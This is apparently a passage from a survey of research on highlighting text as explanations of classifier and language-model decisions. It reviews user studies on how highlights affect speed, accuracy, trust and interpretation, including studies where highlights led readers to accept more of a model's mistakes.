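Without highlights, the score was 0.717 over all abstracts. Good highlights therefore raised it by 0.027 at most, while misleading ones were associated with far lower scores. Some of that drop may be due to the abstracts, because a text that produces misleading highlights may also be hard to classify. The lowest score came from workers who saw some good highlights, which fits the idea that useful highlights made them trust the misleading ones.

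A second experiment used more demanding versions of the social technology task, with long abstracts and useful highlights on 83% of them. With six abstracts on a page instead of three, highlights reduced the median time per abstract by 44%, from 23.4 to 13.1 seconds. In a version with twice as many pages, they reduced it by 34%, from 31.5 to 20.7 seconds. Median accuracy was 67% with and without highlights.

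Highlights also affected who did the work. In the version with six abstracts per page, 41% of the workers assigned to the task with highlights went on to do it, compared with 23% for the task without them, apparently because highlights made the task look easier. The higher rate helps anyone who needs workers, but the difference weakens the comparison of accuracy, because the few who accepted the task without highlights may have been more committed.

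In a third experiment, two summarisation programs and one question-answering program chose the highlights. The researchers judged only 18% to 62% of these highlights useful, depending on the program and the task. None of the three programs improved accuracy, and the combined classifications made with their highlights were worse than those made without highlights on all three questions. The question-answering program searched for supporting evidence even when the abstract was irrelevant to the question, so it sometimes highlighted text that suggested the wrong answer.

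### Faster checking, more belief

People increasingly have to check answers written by AI instead of making the decision themselves. *HoT* (2025), by Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, presents a way to highlight such answers. A language model first repeats the question with its key facts marked, then writes a step-by-step answer and marks where it uses each fact. Software shows each fact and its uses in the same colour. These highlights resemble the span pairs described earlier, except that the model writes the markings itself.

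Sixty-three students each judged whether ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions were correct, with up to two minutes per answer. Each student saw either only highlighted answers or only plain ones. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Correct answers judged correct | 84.5% | 78.8% |
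| Wrong answers judged wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students worked 24% faster with highlights but missed many more mistakes. They were more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was correct. For people who check answers to catch mistakes, the time saved does not justify missing more of them.

The loss is also better established than the gain. The plus-or-minus figures in the published results appear to be standard deviations across students. If they are, and the two groups were about the same size, the 17.4-point drop on wrong answers is about 2.6 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance, while the 5.7-point improvement on correct answers is less than one.

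The scoring rule may have exaggerated both differences. When a student ran out of time, the researchers counted the student as having judged the answer wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. That would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones, which is the pattern in the table.

The highlights could also draw attention away from a mistake. For a question about how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter, the model marked two, missed a third at the end of the passage and answered "2". Students who looked only at the marked facts would have found that they matched the answer. In another case, the model used the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097, and highlighting the numbers doesn't reveal that error.

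Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because language models are right more often than half the time. They estimate an average improvement of 3.3 points across 17 standard tests. If the model is right with probability $M$, the estimated change in percentage points is

$$5.66M - 17.38(1-M)$$

This is positive only if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. The calculation assumes people would judge answers as they did in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong.

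Highlights can improve overall accuracy even when they lead people to accept more of the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gives 100 answers and 10 are wrong. By the figures above, people with highlights would reject about 14 correct answers and accept 4.5 wrong ones, while people without highlights would reject about 19 and accept 2.8. Highlights would therefore reduce total errors from about 22 to 18. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would make only 10 errors but catch none of the model's mistakes.

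### What people prefer

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure and the least informative about decisions. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to compare word highlights with written explanations of why a product review was real or fake. Each participant saw both for six reviews and rated them on a scale from −2 (highlights much better) to +2 (written explanation much better).

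| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Ease of understanding | 1.31 |
| Trust in the system's decision | 1.22 |
| Help with making a decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
| Low mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants strongly preferred the written explanations on every scale. The significance tests treated all 996 ratings as independent, although each person gave six. But even with one rating per participant, the smallest average would be more than eight standard errors from zero.

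One review shows why. Its writer says the product was a Christmas present for a daughter, then later calls it a birthday present for a son. The written explanation pointed out the contradiction, but the highlights marked individual words, and readers had to work out the connection themselves. One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

Participants may not have distinguished between the six qualities. The correlation was 0.99 between satisfaction and ease of understanding, and 0.96 between trust and help with decisions. The ratings therefore mostly reflect a single overall preference, with mental effort as a partial exception. The study didn't measure participants' accuracy, so a high score for "help with making a decision" is not evidence that they decided better. In the hotel study, only about 42% of participants could say which of four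 ranges their own score fell into.

The study didn't measure speed either. Participants had to spend at least two minutes on each review, which removed the main advantage of highlights, saving time. A few still described highlights as quicker to use. Naveed and colleagues note that online shoppers usually make such judgments quickly.

The two explanations also came from different systems. A dedicated fake-review classifier produced the highlights, while ChatGPT 5.0 reclassified the reviews and wrote the explanations. The researchers had interviewed ten people about what makes a review look fake. They included the answers in ChatGPT's instructions and told it to give a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". Participants rated ChatGPT's explanations as more convincing and trustworthy, which shows that it followed its instructions.

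Nobody tested whether the written reasons matched what either system had used. The reasons were designed to match how people reason about fake reviews, so they could be plausible without being faithful. ChatGPT also classified all six reviews correctly, so the study can't show whether its explanations would have persuaded people to accept a mistake. The results for highlighted answers suggest they might have, since students given those answers also became more likely to accept what they read.

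Several participants suggested combining short written explanations with a few highlights. This could show people exactly which words matter and explain why. To test this, researchers would need to include wrong predictions and record people's decisions and how long they take, as well as their ratings. They would also need a version with random highlights, because the hotel study found that these can increase trust too.

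## How short can a highlight be before it misleads?

Short highlights save reading time, but they can leave out the words that give a phrase its meaning. In an experiment with film reviews, people who saw only a highlighted 10% of each review guessed its label no better than people who saw random words. Longer highlights helped, up to about 40% of the text. But 40% won't suit every kind of text, because the minimum length depends on where the evidence lies and whether readers can see the rest.

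### Guessing the label from part of a review

Shen and colleagues took 100 film reviews that LimitedInk had classified correctly and extracted highlights covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each review. For comparison, they chose random text with the same number of words, split into about as many pieces.

On Mechanical Turk, 110 workers completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each. They saw only the selected words, while dots of random length replaced the rest, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. No worker saw the same review twice, because several selections from one review would gradually have revealed the full text.

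With 10% of the text highlighted, workers guessed correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's highlights and 63% with random words. The table gives F1 scores for the longer selections.

| Share of review shown | Negative reviews: highlights | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: highlights | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
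| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The highlights became clearly more useful up to 40%. Going from 40% to 50% helped with positive reviews but not with negative ones.

The gap at 10% is too small to show that the highlights were worse than random words. If workers made the same number of guesses for both kinds of text, each percentage comes from about 585 guesses, and the gap is less than one standard error. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but their test compares the answers workers gave, coded as 1 for positive and 2 for negative, rather than how often those answers were right. One of the reported standard deviations, 0.71, is too large for answers of only 1 and 2, so the comparison probably includes a third answer that workers could choose when a review looked empty.

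The study covers one dataset and one model. Because the model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, guessing its label was the same as judging the real sentiment. The results therefore can't show whether short highlights make people believe a wrong label. The percentages also may not apply to much shorter texts. In the twelve-word restaurant review, 10% is about one word, and "not worth the wait" is a third of the text.

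### Enough for the classifier, too little for a reader

A classifier may need far less text than a person does to choose a label. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) repeatedly removed unimportant words from a text for as long as the prediction stayed the same. In natural language inference, it shortened only the hypothesis, leaving an average of 1.5 words.

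In one example, the premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street". The network labelled this a contradiction with 97.7% confidence. When the hypothesis was reduced to "dancing", the network still predicted a contradiction, with 70.6% confidence, although a person would probably say that "dancing" follows from the premise.

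Feng and colleagues gave people 200 original hypotheses and their shortened versions. People's accuracy was lower on the shortened versions, falling from 76.4% to 27.7% on entailments and from 76.2% to 60.6% on contradictions. It barely changed on neutral examples, where it was already low. When asked to choose between these shortened versions and ones with random words removed, people split almost evenly.

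Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't push a network towards low-confidence predictions on fragments. They then trained the network to give low-confidence predictions on the shortened texts, which raised the average number of remaining words to 2.2 without reducing accuracy. Two words still tell a reader very little, so a highlight can pass the sufficiency test, because the classifier's label doesn't change, and still make no sense to a person.

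### What a short span leaves out

A short highlight can easily leave out a negation. Shen and colleagues show a film review in which a short selection includes "life-affirming" but omits the "not" before it. A short highlight can also leave out a contrast that comes in a later clause. *PromptExp* (2024) describes a language model that labelled "It is a fun movie, but I do not like it" as positive. Someone shown only "a fun movie" would have no reason to doubt the label.

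A short span may also hide who is speaking or what they are speaking about. Shen and colleagues warned their workers about this using the example of a review that calls a film's main character a loser. Out of context, the remark looks like criticism of the film, but it describes the plot, and the reviewer liked the film.

Some evidence is spread over the whole text. The ten people whom Naveed and colleagues interviewed about fake product reviews looked for excessive detail, a balance of good and bad points, and repeated recommendations. One complained of a review that urged readers every line or two to buy the product. Highlighting one recommendation wouldn't show the repetition, and no phrase can show that a review is too long.

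Toxic posts pose a similar problem. *WLV-RIT at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) describes a competition to find the toxic words in posts that people had already judged toxic. In 485 of the 7,939 training posts, the annotators marked no words at all. Some of these cases may reflect disagreement about what counts as toxic, since one unmarked post calls people "silver spoon parasites". Software may still highlight words where annotators marked none, as the system in *UPB at SemEval-2021 Task 5* (2021) did in 295 test posts.

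Sometimes a classifier chooses a label because something is missing from the text. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that it can choose a label by default when it finds no signs of the others. If a research abstract never mentions older adults, no phrase directly shows that the study isn't about them. Ramírez and colleagues suggest highlighting what the study is about instead, or highlighting nothing. Readers are unlikely to notice an omission because, unlike a contradiction or an invented detail, it leaves nothing in the text to find. In a test of written reasoning about images, *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors for both people and AI models to detect.

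A highlight also may not show whether a span supported or opposed the label, such as whether "good" in the restaurant review counted for or against *negative*. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, tested this with the fake hotel reviews described earlier. After a short training session, participants in groups of 80 saw reviews with no highlights, with important words in shades of blue, or with words in red for *deceptive* and green for *genuine*.

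The blue highlights made no significant difference (p = 0.67). Red and green highlights raised accuracy from about 60% to about 70%, and adding the predicted label did not raise it significantly further. The colours may have helped partly by revealing the label. In one example, seven words were red and three were green, so a participant could guess *deceptive* by counting.

Even with coloured highlights, people struggled to see why the marked words mattered, and one participant couldn't "find a rhyme or reason" for them. "Chicago", for example, was a sign of a fake review because people inventing a hotel stay tend to name the city instead of specific places.

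Direction matters for training examples too. In the earlier training comment labelled *non-toxic*, the word "lazy" pushed the classifier away from *toxic*. If the highlight showed only the word, most readers would assume it pushed the classifier toward *toxic*.

### Summary or evidence?

Readers have to guess at whatever a highlight leaves out. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that readers guess by assuming someone marked the text for a purpose. They cite a 1944 experiment in which people attributed emotions and intentions to moving shapes, and they expect people to treat software the same way.

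Readers are likely to interpret a highlight in one of two ways. They may take it for a summary, chosen before the decision and containing everything needed to make it. Or they may take it for evidence, chosen afterwards to support the decision, in which case there may be other reasons for the decision too.

Their example is a review that calls a book holder nice and sturdy but a little too expensive, and says its clamps tend to fall off. They imagine two systems that both label the review positive. One highlights only "nice", while the other highlights enough to summarise the review. The highlight on "nice" gives no way to check a user's claim that sturdiness played no part in the decision. A reader who took "nice" for a summary would also wrongly conclude that the classifier had ignored the price and the clamps.

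A select-and-predict system can't guarantee either interpretation, because the selector may compute the label internally before it selects the words. Jacovi and Goldberg's preferred design, in which the classifier predicts the label first, guarantees only that the highlight is evidence for that label. Their argument draws on psychology and invented examples, and they did not test how readers interpret highlights.

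### Longer words look more important

Readers can also misjudge the importance of the words they do see. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed people short sentences with each word shaded in red, with darker shades for greater importance. People rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model on a scale from 1 to 7.

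In the first two experiments, the shades were random, so any consistent effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings had to come from the readers. A statistical model separated these effects from the effects of the shade and of individual rating habits. The third experiment used real scores from integrated gradients.

| | English reviews, random shades | German sentences, random shades | English reviews, real scores |
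|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 | 25 | 60 |
| Ratings | 7,500 | 3,750 | 9,000 |
| Effect of word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of how many sentences people had already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Effect of the word's rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Effect of positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |

In the first experiment, ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. A longer word has a larger coloured area, which may explain the rise. Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than their shades justified. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. One participant, unsure why a full stop would matter, gave a red one only 3 out of 7.

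The shade still had by far the largest effect, so people did not ignore the explanation. But people can easily underrate short words and punctuation that decide the label, such as a "not" that reverses it or a full stop that is an artifact.

The third experiment also tested two remedies. Replacing the shading with bars of different heights removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the shades to offset the expected errors removed the drift in ratings over the session, but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Neither remedy corrected most of the other effects.

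How important a highlighted word seems also depends on the shading of its neighbours. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the shades were random, a moderately shaded word such as "York" seemed more important if "New" was darker, but a darker neighbour that was unrelated made the word seem less important. The pattern changed somewhat when the shades came from a real attribution method, but neighbours still affected the ratings.

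Jacovi and colleagues question whether explanations should score individual words. They found that readers partly combine the words anyway, which is a reason to try marking whole phrases, but they did not test whether people judge a marked phrase more accurately.

### When short highlights are worth the risk

The right length for a highlight depends on how concentrated the evidence is. A diagnosis can be stated in one phrase, whereas a film review often mixes plot, praise and complaints. Highlighting 40% of a long document would save little reading. In one of the pathology reports described earlier, that would be about 240 words, although the phrases that specialists marked averaged about 2% of the text.

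The other argument for short highlights is speed. In experiments by Ramírez and colleagues, highlights within the full text often saved time. Workers who saw highlights also made fewer mistakes as they gained experience, while those without them did not improve significantly.

Workers spent only one to five seconds more on long documents than on short ones, even when the long ones were over three times as long. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that people relied more on the highlights in long documents. Short highlights are therefore most valuable in long documents, where people are least likely to check the remaining text.

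### Showing more without showing everything

One compromise is to let readers adjust the highlight's length. But with LimitedInk, moving a slider from 10% to 40% would switch to a separately trained model instead of revealing more of the same explanation. A post-hoc method avoids this because it can rank the spans once for a fixed classifier and reveal them in order. *PromptExp* offers explanations at several levels of detail. Participants found its explanations helpful in 27 of 40 cases, though this doesn't show that they understood the model correctly.

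The highlight could also extend to a whole clause. "The service was not worth the wait" keeps both the negation and the subject of the complaint, but a clause may include words the classifier didn't use. A darker shade could mark the high-scoring words, though the experiments on neighbouring words suggest that readers might still overestimate how much the lighter ones mattered.

Keeping the highlight inside its full text lets readers check for context the highlight leaves out, such as negation or contrast, but they may not do so. Workers in Ramírez and colleagues' study could read the whole abstract, yet they still made more mistakes when the highlights were misleading. For a span in a training example, the display should also show the example's label and whether the span supported or opposed the prediction.

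Jacovi and Goldberg propose making the question more specific. A reader picks another label, $\hat c$, and marks some text $h$ that seems to support it. If the classifier also returns $\hat c$ when given only that text, software finds the shortest extension that changes the answer back to the original label, $c$:

$$h_c = \arg\min_{h' \supset h} |h'| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(h') = c$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $|h'|$ is the number of highlighted tokens. A test of an automatic version used a business article about Siemens phones that a classifier had mislabelled as science and technology. Given only the body of the article, the classifier correctly chose *business*. Adding "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" from the headline was enough to bring back the wrong label.

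Even a one-word highlight is informative here, because the reader can see both labels and the text it changes. But the method requires searching through many possible extensions, and Jacovi and Goldberg demonstrated it only on selected examples, without testing it with readers.
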